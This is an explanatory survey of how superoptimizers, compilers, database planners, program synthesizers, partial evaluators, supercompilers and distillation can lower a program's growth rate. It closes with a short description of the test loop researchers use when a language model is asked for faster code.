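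To replace insertion sort with merge sort, a superoptimizer would have to search for a complete program with loops. Even a compact merge sort takes dozens of instructions, and each additional instruction multiplied the size of Bansal and Aiken's search by about two thousand. Loops also make it much harder to prove the replacement correct. Souper can prove that several loop-free ways of counting the 1 bits in a number are equivalent, but for a version with a loop it would first have to write out every pass separately. It could do that for a 64-bit number, but not for a list whose length isn't fixed. Running time is harder to estimate too, because it depends on how many times each loop repeats.

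Bansal and Aiken's linked-list loop shows the same limitation on a small scale. Their tool reduced the loop's nine instructions to five. Its rules covered only what happens within a single pass, so it missed the last improvement an ordinary compiler makes, which is to keep the current position in a register between passes.

### Superoptimizers for neural networks

Recent superoptimizers work on tensor programs, the calculations inside neural networks. A tensor is an array of numbers, such as a matrix, and a single operation like matrix multiplication stands for several nested loops. A superoptimizer can therefore change how much work the loops do by rearranging a few operations.

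*Prism* (Wu, Padon and colleagues, 2026) traces this line of work to TASO, a 2019 system that listed small combinations of tensor operations and used equivalent pairs as replacement rules. *Mirage* (2024) extended the search to the way a graphics processor (GPU) divides each operation among its many threads, and outperformed existing optimizers by a factor of 1.1 to 2.9. Prism searches whole families of programs at once by leaving details such as block sizes open until it has proved a family correct.

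*Unleashing the Power of Equality Saturation for Tensor Program Superoptimization* (Zhan, Xia and colleagues, 2026) presents EquiForge, which builds on Denali's idea. EquiForge stores all known equivalent forms of a calculation in a shared structure called an e-graph. For matrices A, B and C, the e-graph would hold both AB + AC and A(B + C), which gives the same result with one multiplication instead of two. EquiForge then generates complete programs from the e-graph and times the most promising ones on a GPU.

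Much of the speedup comes from moving less data. Many neural networks rescale the rows of a matrix and then multiply it by another matrix. EquiForge does the multiplication first and rescales the result, so it can combine all the steps into one GPU program without writing intermediate results to main memory. In one test, this made the code 2.74 times faster than code from torch.compile, the compiler in the machine-learning library PyTorch. Axon, a superoptimizer for Amazon's Trainium chips, found a similar reordering, which lets one part of the chip multiply while other parts calculate the scaling factors (Kothari, Zhu and colleagues, *Axon*, 2026).

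| Tool | Largest speedup over a compiler | Speedup over a stronger alternative |
|---|---|---|
| Prism (April 2026) | 4.9× | up to 2.2× over other superoptimizers |
| Axon (June 2026) | 19× | up to 1.35× over hand-tuned code |
| EquiForge (September 2026) | 5.84× | 1.32× on average over the fastest alternative tested |

The measured speedup depends heavily on the baseline. Axon's 19-fold speedup is over Amazon's own compiler. Its speedup over expert code is at most 1.35-fold, which suggests that the compiler's output was often far from the best available. EquiForge beat the fastest alternative in 18 of 21 tests of common neural-network operations and was 6–12% slower in the other three, which all involved the same pair of operations.

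Unlike the earlier tools, tensor superoptimizers can also find asymptotic program-relative gains. One of EquiForge's rules is that (AB)C equals A(BC). If A and B are n-by-n matrices and C is a single column, multiplying A by B first takes about n³ multiplications, while multiplying B by C first takes 2n². At n = 1,000, the second order needs 500 times fewer multiplications, and the advantage grows with n. The rule is textbook algebra, so the gain is not frontier-relative.

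EquiForge made a related improvement to attention, the step in which a language model compares the current token (a word or part of a word) with earlier ones. One variant of attention uses only the first four tokens and the most recent 4,096. EquiForge's program skipped the tokens in between, so the work in this step stops growing once the text exceeds about 4,100 tokens. A program that calculated every comparison and then discarded the unneeded ones would take time proportional to the length of the text. With 32,000 tokens, the complete layer, which includes much other work, ran 1.48 times faster than with torch.compile.

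In a similar variant that uses only the latest 4,096 tokens, EquiForge did not find the same shortcut, and one part of its program still went through the whole text. The speedup over torch.compile was only 1.06×. Zhan and colleagues had EquiForge choose programs by their measured time at particular sizes, here 16,000 tokens, so a lower growth rate helped only if it made a program faster at that size.

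## When do compilers and database planners change a growth rate?

Ordinary compilers occasionally lower a growth rate, most simply by replacing a loop with a formula. This C function adds up the whole numbers from 0 to n−1:

```c
int sum(int n) {
    int total = 0;
    for (int i = 0; i < n; i++)
        total += i;
    return total;
}
```

The loop makes n passes, so the running time is O(n). Godbolt (2025), in *When compilers surprise you*, shows that Clang, the C compiler built on LLVM, turns such a loop into a calculation equivalent to this:

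```c
int sum(int n) {
    if (n <= 0) return 0;
    return (long long)(n - 1) * (n - 2) / 2 + (n - 1);
}
```

The result simplifies to the textbook formula n(n−1)/2 and takes the same few instructions to compute for any n. At one nanosecond per pass, the loop would take one second for n = 1,000,000,000.

The longer form comes from the way LLVM analyses loops. It describes a changing variable by its starting value and its differences. After the first four passes, total is 0, 1, 3 and 6. It rises by 1, then 2, then 3, so the increases themselves grow by 1 each time. A quantity that starts at a, first rises by b, and has increases that grow by c will, k passes later, equal

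a + b·k + c·k(k−1)/2

With a = 0, b = 1, c = 1 and k = n−1, this is the expression in the second function. The method works for any variable whose repeated differences eventually become constant. It doesn't work for the sum of an array, because no formula gives the array's contents.

The compiler also has to recognize the loop. It first rewrites code into standard forms, so that different ways of writing the same thing look alike. One function in Godbolt's *You can't fool the optimiser* (2025) adds x to y by increasing y one step at a time, and the compiler reduces it to x + y. But small changes can prevent the replacement. The Rust forum thread *Why does Iterator::fold sometimes optimize to a closed-form formula* reports that LLVM replaces a summing loop with a formula when its condition is i < n but not when it is i <= n. A likely reason is that i <= n is always true when n is the largest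 number the type can hold. The Rust loop would then run forever, and the formula would not be equivalent.

### Moving work out of loops

A compiler can also lower a growth rate by moving a slow calculation out of a loop. This code counts the spaces in a string:

```c
for (size_t i = 0; i < strlen(s); i++)
    if (s[i] == ' ') spaces++;
```

C doesn't store a string's length, so `strlen` reads characters until it reaches the zero that marks the end. A loop over the string that calls `strlen` in its condition repeats this scan on every pass, which takes O(n²) time, or about a trillion character reads for a million characters. Compilers treat `strlen` as a function that only reads memory. If nothing in the loop can change the string, they move the call before the loop, and the running time falls to O(n).

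If the loop instead converted each letter to lower case, it would write to the string. Writing a zero would shorten the string, so the compiler must keep the repeated calls unless it can prove that the loop never writes one. A programmer can see that lower-casing a letter never produces a zero, but the compiler often can't prove it.

Tail-call elimination lowers the growth rate of memory use but not of running time. Each function call normally reserves some memory until it returns. If a function's last step is to call itself, the current call no longer needs its memory, so the compiler can replace the new call with a jump back to the start of the function. At 48 bytes per call, a million nested calls would take 48 megabytes, more than the 8 megabytes that Linux typically allows for them. With the jump, the function uses 48 bytes in total but still performs a million steps.

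*GLORE* (Ding and Shen, 2017) extended the idea of moving work out of loops so that it applies to whole inner loops. One of its examples repeatedly adds up a[i] + b[i]·w over N elements, with a different w each time. Each term changes with w, but the total is always A + B·w, where A and B are the sums of the two arrays, so GLORE computes A and B only once. For W values of w, the running time falls from O(N·W) to O(N + W).

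Ding and Shen tested GLORE on 21 programs. Nine repeated the work of entire loops, and on six of these the speedup kept growing with the size of the loops. Two of the six were the paper's own illustrative examples. The other 12 programs repeated only smaller expressions, and their speedups were constant factors averaging about 1.4. Ordinary compilers avoid many of the rearrangements GLORE makes because floating-point arithmetic rounds results, so adding the same numbers in a different order can change the answer slightly.

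### How a database planner chooses an algorithm

Database planners routinely change growth rates. A SQL query describes the rows the user wants but not how to find them, so the planner has to choose an algorithm.

Suppose a query matches orders with customers by customer number. A nested-loop join compares every row of one table with every row of the other. A hash join puts one table's rows into a hash table keyed by customer number, then looks up each row of the other table in it. Each lookup takes roughly constant time. For two tables of n rows each, the nested loop makes n² comparisons, while the hash join handles 2n rows. The times below assume 10 nanoseconds per comparison and 100 nanoseconds per row hashed or looked up.

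| Rows in each table | Nested loop: comparisons | Time | Hash join: rows handled | Time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 1 million | 10 ms | 2,000 | 0.2 ms |
| 100,000 | 10 billion | 100 s | 200,000 | 20 ms |
| 10 million | 100 trillion | 12 days | 20 million | 2 s |

The crossover is at 20 rows. A hash join needs an equality condition, and it can't avoid quadratic growth if the result itself has n² rows. A third method, the merge join, sorts both tables and goes through them side by side.

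A nested loop can be faster than a hash join even on large tables. If the query concerns only three customers and the orders table has an index (a sorted structure for finding rows quickly), a nested loop needs three index searches, while a hash join would read all ten million orders. The planner therefore estimates how many rows each step will produce and how much work each method will take, then picks the method that takes the least. In effect, it works out the crossover size separately for each query.

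The order in which a database joins tables can also change the growth rate. A shop might have 100,000 customers, a million orders and five million order lines, and need a list of everything bought by the 20 customers in one town. A plan that starts with those customers reaches their 200 orders and then the 1,000 lines in those orders. A plan that first joins all orders with all lines produces five million rows, of which the query needs 1,000. If the shop's total sales grow but its sales in the town don't, the work in the first plan barely increases, while the work in the second grows in proportion to total sales.

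Ten tables can be joined one after another in 3,628,800 orders. Instead of trying them all, database planners find the join they estimate to be fastest for each pair of tables, then use those results for each set of three, and so on. This takes much less work because ten tables have only 1,023 non-empty subsets. PostgreSQL, a widely used database, switches by default to a randomized search when a query joins 12 or more tables.

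Planners can also choose bad plans, because their row counts are estimates. Many assume that conditions are independent. If 5% of the cars in a table of a million are Hondas and 1% are Civics, such a planner would estimate 500 Honda Civics. There are actually 10,000, because every Civic is a Honda. A nested loop chosen for 500 rows then runs 20 times as many iterations as planned.

### Simplifying reductions

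A reduction combines many values into one with an operation such as addition or maximum. Gupta and Rajopadhye (2006), in *Simplifying reductions*, described a way to lower the growth rate of programs that compute many overlapping reductions. The simplest example is the prefix sum, in which each output is the sum of all inputs so far:

```c
for (i = 0; i < N; i++) {
    Y[i] = 0;
    for (j = 0; j <= i; j++)
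        Y[i] += X[j];
}
```

For a million inputs this takes about 500 billion additions. The method uses the polyhedral model, which represents each pass through nested loops as a point with whole-number coordinates. Here the points (i, j) with 0 ≤ j ≤ i < N form a triangle, and simplification takes three steps:

1. Find a direction in which the program reads the same input. Point (i+1, j) reads X[j], as does (i, j), so one such direction is a step of 1 in i.
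2. Shift the triangle by that step. Wherever the shifted copy overlaps the original, the program is repeating additions that it already made for the previous output.
3. Delete the overlap and reuse the previous output. Only the points on the diagonal edge, where j = i, remain.

The result is a program with O(N) running time:

```c
Y[0] = X[0];
for (i = 1; i < N; i++)
    Y[i] = Y[i-1] + X[i];
```

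Three nested loops form a solid instead of a triangle, and one shift reduces the work to some of its faces. The method can then try another shift on each face, and every successful shift lowers the exponent by one.

Shifting the triangle the other way also works for sums, but it computes Y[i] by subtracting X[i+1] from Y[i+1]. A maximum can't be undone this way, because knowing the largest of ten numbers isn't enough to find the largest of the first nine. The 2006 method can therefore fail when both directions require removing a value, as in finding the largest value between positions i and 2i for every i.

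Narmour, Yuki and Rajopadhye (2023), in *Maximal Simplification of Polyhedral Reductions*, solved this by splitting the problem. For i between N/2 and N, every range from i to 2i contains position N. One backward pass from N finds the maximum from i to N for each i, and one forward pass finds the maximum from N to 2i. Repeating this for smaller values of i, with N halved each time, keeps the total work linear. Narmour and colleagues proved that with such splits a compiler can always exploit all the available reuse, provided no input depends on an earlier output. They implemented the components but not a complete automatic tool.

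Many statistical programs have inputs that depend on earlier outputs. *Simplifying Dependent Reductions in the Polyhedral Model* (Yang, Atkinson and Carbin, 2020) handles these by choosing shifts that agree with the order in which the program must compute its results. Of 11 probabilistic inference programs, 10 improved by a factor of at least N, the size of the input data, which typically ranges from 10,000 to a million. Measured speedups ranged from 1.1-fold to over a million-fold, with a median of 37. The baseline was code that followed the mathematical definitions directly. Programmers normally make these improvements by hand, so the speedup over existing software would be much smaller.

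The first complete, fully automatic version of the 2006 method came 18 years later. In *Simplification of Polyhedral Reductions in Practice*, Narmour, Yuki and colleagues (2024) tested it on a step in predicting how an RNA molecule folds, which takes O(N⁴) time for a molecule of N bases if programmed directly. The compiler produced four O(N³) algorithms in 34 seconds. Lyngsø and colleagues had published one of them in 1999, and the other three were new.

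All three new algorithms had a lower growth rate than the direct program, but none improved on the best known rate, and for large N they needed 8% to 33% more loop passes than the 1999 algorithm. If the tool had existed in 1998, the same output would have been a discovery. The algorithms were also usable, since Narmour and colleagues ran all four programs on problem sizes from 100 to 3,000 and confirmed the cubic growth.

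### Generating a program from a specification

Some tools generate a program from a description of its result. Cozy does this for data structures, the ways programs organize stored information. In *Generalized Data Structure Synthesis*, Loncaric, Ernst and Torlak (2018) applied Cozy to Openfire, a chat server that has to decide whether one user should appear in another's contact list. The first user must belong to a group that is either visible to everyone or shared with the second user.

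Following the rule literally means searching the list of memberships for each group, which takes time proportional to the number of groups times the number of memberships. With 1,000 groups and 20,000 memberships, that is up to 20 million checks. Cozy's version also stores whether each user belongs to a group visible to everyone, a list of each user's other groups, and a table of all memberships. It then needs only one check for each group the first user belongs to, perhaps ten in all.

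The stored information must stay correct when someone joins a group. Cozy works out what each such event changes, treats that as a new question to answer efficiently, and repeats the process until it reaches its time limit, which was three hours in the tests. Cozy's code has a much lower growth rate than the specification, but people who write such servers don't follow the specification literally either. *Fast synthesis of fast collections* (Loncaric, Torlak and Ernst, 2016) found that an earlier version's data structures matched the performance of handwritten ones in its four case studies. A summary of the later work, *Generalized data structure synthesis* (2018), reports that Cozy's data structures often matched handwritten ones with a tenth as much code to write.

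*Synthesis with Asymptotic Resource Bounds* (Hu, Cyphert and colleagues, 2021) introduced SynPlexity, a tool that lets the user specify a program's growth rate as well as its result. When an older tool without this option, SynQuid, is asked to multiply x by y using simpler operations such as addition, doubling and halving, it produces a program that adds y to itself x times. If the user asks SynPlexity for O(log x), it considers only programs that call themselves at most once, on a number half as large, and do a constant amount of other work. It finds one that multiplies half of x by y, doubles the result, and adds y if x is odd. For x = 1,000,000, this takes about 20 steps instead of a million.

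SynPlexity solved 68 of 77 test problems, including merge sort. On ten, it found a more efficient program than SynQuid had. Hu and colleagues describe one improvement from quadratic to linear time, but don't say how many of the other nine were asymptotic. ReSyn, the tool in Knoth, Wang and colleagues' *Resource-Guided Program Synthesis* (2019), requires an exact linear limit on the number of steps, so the user can't specify a bound such as n log n. SynPlexity accepts such bounds but doesn't control the constant factor.

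### Automatic differentiation

Automatic differentiation is a borderline case. It turns a program that computes a function into one that computes the function's gradient, which describes how the output responds to a small change in each input. The obvious way to compute a gradient is to run the program once, then rerun it after changing each input in turn, which takes n + 1 runs for n inputs. Reverse-mode automatic differentiation typically takes three to five times the work of a single run, regardless of the number of inputs.

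For a product of n numbers, the derivative with respect to each number is the product of all the others, so computing each derivative separately takes about n² multiplications. Reverse-mode automatic differentiation first computes the product from left to right and stores every intermediate result. It then goes back from right to left, keeping a running product of the numbers it has passed. Each derivative is the stored product of everything to the left times the running product of everything to the right. This takes about 3n multiplications, or about 3,000 instead of a million when n = 1,000. For other functions, the backward pass uses the chain rule in the same way. The program has to store its intermediate results, which takes memory, or recompute them.

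Reverse-mode automatic differentiation is asymptotically faster than computing a gradient by changing one input at a time. This is very useful for training neural networks, since a network with a billion parameters requires a gradient with a billion components at every step. It is a borderline case because the tool generates a program for a different task instead of speeding up the original, and someone who already knew the method could write that program by hand.

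### Where the better algorithms come from

These tools accept only certain kinds of programs or descriptions, which lets them avoid the limits set by Rice's theorem. An SQL query doesn't specify the order of work. The polyhedral model requires loop limits and array indices to be linear expressions, and Cozy has its own small specification language.

Algebraic laws then tell the tool which changes are safe. GLORE's rearrangement relies on the distributive law, and the prefix sum on the fact that additions can be grouped in any way. The tools also use algorithms and theorems that people worked out beforehand. Programmers put the hash join into the database, and SynPlexity's rule for O(log x) comes from a textbook theorem about recursive programs. The new RNA algorithms show that combining known laws can produce something unfamiliar, but the result still depended on a form of reuse that Gupta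 and Rajopadhye had described in general. (Tools that transform recursive programs follow similar rules.)

Nobody appears to have published a count of how often production compilers lower a growth rate in ordinary software. A grant abstract on Grantome for work on reductions calls lowering it an "almost unheard of" goal in compilation. Gupta and Rajopadhye say that significant parts of two collections of scientific benchmarks have loops of the form their method accepts, but a loop can have that form without repeating any work. Narmour and colleagues credit Ding and Shen with finding asymptotic inefficiencies in nine of the 30 programs in another collection, Polybench, and in two equation solvers in actual use. These findings suggest that some numerical code could be improved this way, but they provide little evidence about web servers or office software.

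Calculations that a compiler can simply move out of a loop may be rare in source code. Ding and Shen found almost none in their benchmarks, and suggested that they are more common in the low-level code that compilers generate, such as memory address calculations. Moving such a short calculation saves only a constant factor. To measure how often compilers lower a growth rate, someone could compile a large collection of software and record every loop that LLVM replaces with a formula and every linear-time call that it moves out of a loop. They would also have to run the programs, because a loop that never makes more than ten passes gains little from a lower growth rate.

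## Why do partial evaluators stop at linear speedups?

People often run a program many times with part of its input unchanged. For example, a graphics program may draw one scene from hundreds of angles. A partial evaluator takes the program and the unchanging input, carries out every calculation that depends only on that input, and writes a new program that does the rest. Jones, Gomard and Sestoft (1993), in *Partial Evaluation and Automatic Program Generation*, call the new program the residual program.

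This function raises x to the power n:

```c
long power(long x, int n) {
    long result = 1;
    while (n > 0) {
        result = result * x;
        n = n - 1;
    }
    return result;
}
```

If n is always 3, a partial evaluator can go through the loop without knowing x. It does the tests and subtractions on n immediately and writes out the multiplications by x for later:

```c
long power_3(long x) {
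    return x * x * x;
}
```

The original performs four tests, three subtractions and three multiplications, while the residual program performs two multiplications. For large n, the original performs about three times as many operations. A programmer could do much better by squaring repeatedly, which computes x¹⁰⁰⁰ in 14 multiplications instead of 999. The partial evaluator doesn't produce this faster method because it only performs some of the original program's steps in advance.

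Partial evaluation is best known for its use on interpreters. An interpreter runs other programs, so its input is a program's text and that program's data. To run the line `total = total + price`, it has to read the line, identify the addition, find the two stored values and add them. Most of this work depends only on the text. If the text is fixed, a partial evaluator can do that work in advance, and the residual program is a compiled version of the text.

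The University of Texas' *Partial Evaluation* gives a rule of thumb that interpreted programs take ten times as long as compiled ones, which suggests how much partial evaluation could gain. Gains on other programs can be smaller. The University of Washington's *Partial evaluation, program specialization, run-time compilation* lists a ray tracer that ran 1.5 to 3 times faster after specialization to one scene, and a Fourier transform program that ran 1.5 to 4 times faster.

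### The linear-speedup theorem

Jones, Gomard and Sestoft proved that a simple partial evaluator can produce only constant-factor speedups. Let s be the fixed input and d the varying input. For every s there is a number c(s) such that, for every d,

time of original on (s, d) ≤ c(s) · time of residual program on d

Researchers call this a linear speedup, because the old running time is at most a fixed multiple of the new one.

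The proof follows the original program as it runs. At any moment, the program is at some line, and some of its variables have values that depend only on s. In the power function, for example, it might be at the multiplication with n = 2. The partial evaluator treats each combination of a line and known values as a separate place in the program. It can finish only if there are finitely many places, say K.

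If the original program took more than K steps in a row without doing anything that depends on d, it would reach the same line twice with the same known values, and would then repeat the same steps forever. A program that stops therefore takes at most K such steps in a row. These are the steps that the partial evaluator can remove, so each step of the residual program replaces at most K + 1 original steps, where K depends on s but not on d. If some steps take longer than others, the limit on the speedup is higher by a fixed factor.

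### A factor that depends on the fixed input

The theorem doesn't limit how fast c(s) grows with s, and searching a text for a pattern shows how large c(s) can become. A simple search program lines up the pattern with the start of the text and compares letters until one differs. It then shifts the pattern by one letter and starts comparing again from the pattern's first letter.

Sørensen, Glück and Jones (1996), in *A positive supercompiler*, use the pattern AAB and a text that begins AAA. The first two letters match and the third doesn't. A simple string-matching program then shifts the pattern by one letter and compares two As it has already read. The Knuth-Morris-Pratt algorithm, published in 1977, avoids this by working out from the pattern how far it can skip after a mismatch at each position.

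The difference is largest for repetitive patterns. If the pattern is 999 As followed by a B, and the text is a million As, the simple program makes 1,000 comparisons at each of 999,001 positions, almost a billion in total. A program specialized to search the Knuth-Morris-Pratt way needs about two comparisons per letter, or two million. That is about 500 times fewer, and the ratio stays about the same for longer texts. With a 2,000-letter pattern of the same kind, the ratio would be about 1,000. The speedup is therefore a constant factor for any one pattern, but it grows without limit as the pattern gets longer.

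An ordinary partial evaluator doesn't turn a simple string search program into one like Knuth-Morris-Pratt unless someone first rewrites the simple program substantially. It tracks only values it can compute from the pattern, so when a comparison shows that a letter in the text is an A, it doesn't use that fact to skip later comparisons. Supercompilers do use such facts, and Sørensen and colleagues showed that theirs derives a program very similar to Knuth-Morris-Pratt from the simple one.

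### Deforestation and supercompilation

Functional programs, which compute results without changing stored data, often build a list only to use it once. One function might produce the list n, n − 1, …, 0 and another add up its items. Deforestation, which Philip Wadler introduced, combines the two into a function that adds n to the result for n − 1, so the program never builds the list. The combined function still takes n steps. Deforestation can merge five passes over a list into one, but it doesn't change how the time for a pass grows with the list's length.

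Chen and Parreaux (2024), in *The Long Way to Deforestation*, tested a deforestation tool called Lumberhack on 38 standard benchmark programs. Seventeen ran an average of 16.6% faster, 19 hardly changed, and two ran slightly slower. The average speedup over all 38 was 8.2%, and the compiled programs were 1.79 times as large.

Supercompilation, which Valentin Turchin conceived in the early 1970s, combines the effects of partial evaluation and deforestation. A supercompiler runs the program without knowing its input. Whenever the next step depends on an unknown value, it considers each possibility separately, which produces a tree of all the states the program could reach. If a state matches an earlier one except for the names of its variables, the supercompiler loops back to the earlier state. If states keep growing without matching, it replaces part of a state with a variable so that the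 process can end with a finite graph, which is the new program.

Morten Sørensen proved in 1994 that positive supercompilation, a simplified form of Turchin's method, gives at most linear speedups. The reason is similar to the one for partial evaluation. Each link in the finished diagram replaces a fixed number of original steps, and the diagram has finitely many links, so no step of the new program can replace more than some fixed number of original steps.

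*Lambda Calculi and Linear Speedups* (2002) proves a similar limit for the basic rule of functional programming, which replaces a function call with the function's body and inserts the argument. If the language evaluates each argument at most once, no series of these replacements changes the running time by more than a constant factor. In a language that re-evaluates an argument each time the function uses it, a single replacement can change the growth rate.

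Constant factors can still be worthwhile. In *Call-by-need supercompilation*, Bolingbroke (2013) added a supercompiler to the Glasgow Haskell Compiler, the main compiler for the functional language Haskell. The supercompiler improved benchmark running times by a geometric mean of 42% and reduced memory allocation by 34%. But Chen and Parreaux note that it made compilation about 1,000 times slower in some tests and the code sometimes grew exponentially. A developer of an earlier version told them the speedups had never outweighed the extra code.

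Specialization can even make a program slower. In *Resource-Bounded Partial Evaluation*, Debray specialized a program that multiplies every element of one list by every element of another and adds up the products. With one list fixed, the partial evaluator unrolled the whole inner loop into a long sequence of instructions. The result was about 25% faster than the original for short lists, but slower for lists of about 7,000 elements or more, because the instructions no longer fitted in the processor's cache.

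Specialization also misses an algebraic shortcut in Debray's program. The sum of all the products equals the sum of the first list times the sum of the second, so for two lists of 7,000 numbers, one multiplication and about 14,000 additions could replace 49 million multiplications. To find this shortcut, a tool would have to apply the distributive law, as the loop optimizer GLORE does.

### Folding, unfolding and insight

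In 1977, Rod Burstall and John Darlington described a more flexible way to transform programs. Their method uses unfolding, which inlines a function call, and folding, which does the reverse by replacing an expression that matches a function's definition with a call to that function. The user can also apply laws of arithmetic and define new functions.

Zhu (1994), in *How powerful are folding/unfolding transformations*, discusses their treatment of the Fibonacci numbers, in which each number is the sum of the previous two:

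f(0) = 1, f(1) = 1, f(n+2) = f(n+1) + f(n)

Run directly, this definition takes exponential time because it recomputes the same values again and again. Computing f(40) takes about 331 million calls. To avoid this, a person defines a new function that returns two neighbouring Fibonacci numbers, g(n) = (f(n+1), f(n)). The rest is mechanical:

1. By the definition of g, g(n+1) = (f(n+2), f(n+1)).
2. Unfolding f(n+2) gives (f(n+1) + f(n), f(n+1)).
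3. Both f(n+1) and f(n) are parts of g(n). Folding gives g(n+1) = (u + v, u), where (u, v) = g(n).

Each value of g now takes one addition, starting from g(0) = (1, 1), so the running time is linear. But the definition of g does not come from the rules. Researchers call inventing such a definition the "eureka" step. Jones (2012), in *Superlinear speedup (Work in Progress)*, observed that many published transformations with asymptotic gains seemed to need this step, and that this made them very difficult to automate.

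Zhu proved that even with a good eureka step, fold/unfold can reduce the depth of recursion, meaning the number of calls in progress at once, by at most a constant factor. The Fibonacci example doesn't violate this limit, because the original program makes millions of calls to compute f(40) but never has more than 40 in progress. Insertion sort on n items goes about n calls deep and merge sort only about log₂n, so no series of fold/unfold steps can turn insertion sort into merge sort, or a linear search into a binary search.

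The proof relies on the fact that one unfolding at most doubles the number of levels that a call covers. A transformation with a fixed number of unfoldings can thus reduce the depth only by a fixed factor. Frühwirth (2023), in *Runtime Repeated Recursion Unfolding in CHR*, gets around this by unfolding while the program runs, as many times as the input requires. For a function that adds the numbers from 1 to N by computing N + sum(N−1), the first two unfoldings give

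sum(N) = 2N − 1 + sum(N−2)

sum(N) = 4N − 6 + sum(N−4)

About 20 unfoldings are enough for N = 1,000,000, and the program then uses each of the resulting rules at most once. The same method reduced an insertion sort from O(n²) to O(n log n). However, Frühwirth had to work out by hand how to simplify the unfolded rules for each problem.

### Distillation

In 2007 Geoff Hamilton introduced distillation, a fully automatic method that can lower a growth rate. Its standard example is this program for reversing a list:

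```haskell
nrev []     = []
nrev (x:xs) = app (nrev xs) [x]

app []     ys = ys
app (x:xs) ys = x : app xs ys
```

Here `[]` is the empty list, `x:xs` is a list with first item `x` and remaining items `xs`, and `app` joins two lists. To reverse a list, `nrev` reverses everything after the first item and then puts that item at the end. Each time, `app` copies the whole reversed part, so the running time is O(n²). Reversing 1,000 items takes 499,500 copying steps.

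Hamilton (2009), in *Extracting the Essence of Distillation*, shows how a distiller makes it linear. With some variables renamed, the derivation goes as follows:

1. Run `nrev` on an unknown list. If the list starts with a and continues with r, the program has to compute `app (nrev r) [a]`.
2. Consider what r could be. If it is empty, the answer is `a : []`, the list containing only a. If it starts with b and continues with t, the program has to compute `app (app (nrev t) [b]) [a]`.
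3. Do the same for t. If it is empty, the answer is `b : (a : [])`. Otherwise, the program has to compute a still longer expression.
4. Compare the tree of possibilities that begins at step 2 with the one that begins at step 3. Both return an answer if the remaining list is empty and continue in the same way if it isn't. Only their answers differ.
5. Replace the `[]` at the end of both answers with a variable v. They become `a : v` and `b : (a : v)`.
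6. The second tree is now a copy of the first, with b in place of a, t in place of r, and `a : v` in place of v. Name the first tree `f a r v`, and replace the second with the call `f b t (a : v)`.

The result is this program:

```haskell
nrev []    = []
nrev (a:r) = f a r []

f a []    v = a : v
f a (b:t) v = f b t (a : v)
```

To reverse [1, 2, 3], the program computes `f 1 [2,3] []`, then `f 2 [3] [1]`, then `f 3 [] [2,1]`, and returns [3, 2, 1]. It handles each item once, so it runs in O(n) time.

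A supercompiler can't do step 4 because it compares individual expressions, and here the expressions keep getting longer, so none matches an earlier one. A distiller compares whole trees, which have the same structure however many calls to `app` the expressions contain. This is also why the speedup can exceed a constant factor. In the original program, each further item adds another call to `app`, so one pass through the new loop can replace a number of steps that grows with the list.

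Earlier methods could make the same improvement if someone supplied the law that joining lists is associative, meaning that the grouping of the joins doesn't matter, but distillation doesn't need that law. Jones reports that distillation also turned the exponential Fibonacci program into a linear one without anyone supplying the function g. While studying how distillation works, Jones and Hamilton found a similar speedup for a program that computes 1! + 2! + … + n!. For n = 1,000, computing each factorial from scratch takes 499,500 multiplications, while multiplying the previous factorial by the next number takes 999.

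### Reusing earlier results

Memoization also avoids repeated work, by saving the result of each function call as the program runs and looking it up if the program makes the same call again. It reduces the 331 million calls for f(40) to 79, most of which do little more than look up a value or add two numbers. In Python, a programmer can turn it on for a function by adding one line.

Memoization lowers a program's growth rate only when calls repeat. It doesn't help `nrev`, because reversing a list of different items never makes the same call twice. It also uses memory, and it's safe only for functions that always return the same result for the same input and have no side effects, such as printing.

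Finite differencing updates a result instead of recomputing it. For example, a program might calculate a 365-day moving average for each of 10,000 days. Adding up every window separately takes about 3.6 million additions. Adding the newest value to the previous total and subtracting the oldest takes only about 20,000 additions and subtractions, because the work per day no longer depends on the length of the window. An automatic tool can make this optimization if it has a rule for updating each operation's result after each kind of change to its input. The data-structure generator Cozy uses a similar method to keep stored information up to date.

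An incremental computation system records which of a program's results depend on which inputs, and after a change it recalculates only the affected results, much as a spreadsheet does. The gain depends on how the program is organized, which recording dependencies doesn't change. If a program adds a million numbers from left to right, changing the first number affects every later subtotal. If it adds them in pairs, then adds the pairs, and so on, the change affects only about 20 subtotals.

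People can also find such improvements while trying to specialize a program. Amtoft (1999), in *Partial Evaluation for Constraint-Based Program Analyses*, built a partial evaluator to speed up a program-analysis algorithm. The speedup was "pretty limited", but the work helped Amtoft understand the algorithm better and led to an incremental version.

### Why these methods stayed on small programs

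Distillation takes a lot of computation because it has to compare each new tree with many earlier ones, and the number of trees can grow very quickly. Chen and Parreaux ran Hamilton's publicly available distiller on 66 small programs averaging 16 lines each. It failed to finish within a reasonable time on seven, while a supercompiler and a deforestation tool each failed on three. It also crashed on the program "msort", and its output for "isort" contained undefined variables.

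More recent theory doesn't solve this problem. *The Next 700 Program Transformers* (Hamilton, 2021) describes a hierarchy of methods in which supercompilation is level 1, distillation is level 2, and each higher level builds on those below. Hamilton proves that the method at every level eventually stops, but not that it stops soon enough to be useful.

Chen and Parreaux also argue that a compiler shouldn't try to improve growth rates. A programmer might come to depend on an optimization that turns a quadratic program into a linear one. A small edit or a new compiler version could then prevent the optimization and make the program unusably slow. They compare this to database planners, where a slight change to a query can have the same effect. The risk is real, but database users accept it because they would otherwise have to choose every algorithm themselves. A compiler could also reduce the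 risk by reporting the improvement, so the programmer can write it into the source code.

Functional programs are easier to transform because their functions don't change stored data, so a tool can merge, move or remove a calculation without checking whether another part of the program relies on its side effects. Most software is not written this way. Even for deforestation, Chen and Parreaux leave programs with side effects to future work.

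There may also be little demand for these improvements. The examples that made distillation known are all program-relative gains. Programmers already knew how to reverse a list or compute Fibonacci numbers in linear time, and standard libraries include a fast reverse function. Distillation would be more valuable if it found such improvements in ordinary code where programmers had missed them. Jones said in 2012 that it was not yet clear which programs distillation could speed up so dramatically, and tests on 16-line programs can't show how often it would do so in large ones.

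## Do language models change the algorithm when asked for faster code?

A language model can change a program in any way that a programmer can. It doesn't need a rewrite rule for each improvement or a special input language, and it has met merge sort, hash tables and the fast Fourier transform many times in training. The limits that kept distillation on very small programs therefore don't apply to it. But a model offers no guarantee that its code is correct, or even faster, so researchers usually put it in a loop:

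1. The model reads the program and writes a changed version.
2. A test program runs the new version and checks its answers.
3. If the answers are right, the test program times it.
4. The test program keeps the fastest correct version and reports the results to the model, which tries again until its budget runs out.

Optimization with a language model relies on tests, as Massalin's superoptimizer did, but the model proposes a few plausible programs instead of listing every possible one. The search keeps whichever program runs fastest on the test inputs, whether the speedup is constant-factor or asymptotic.

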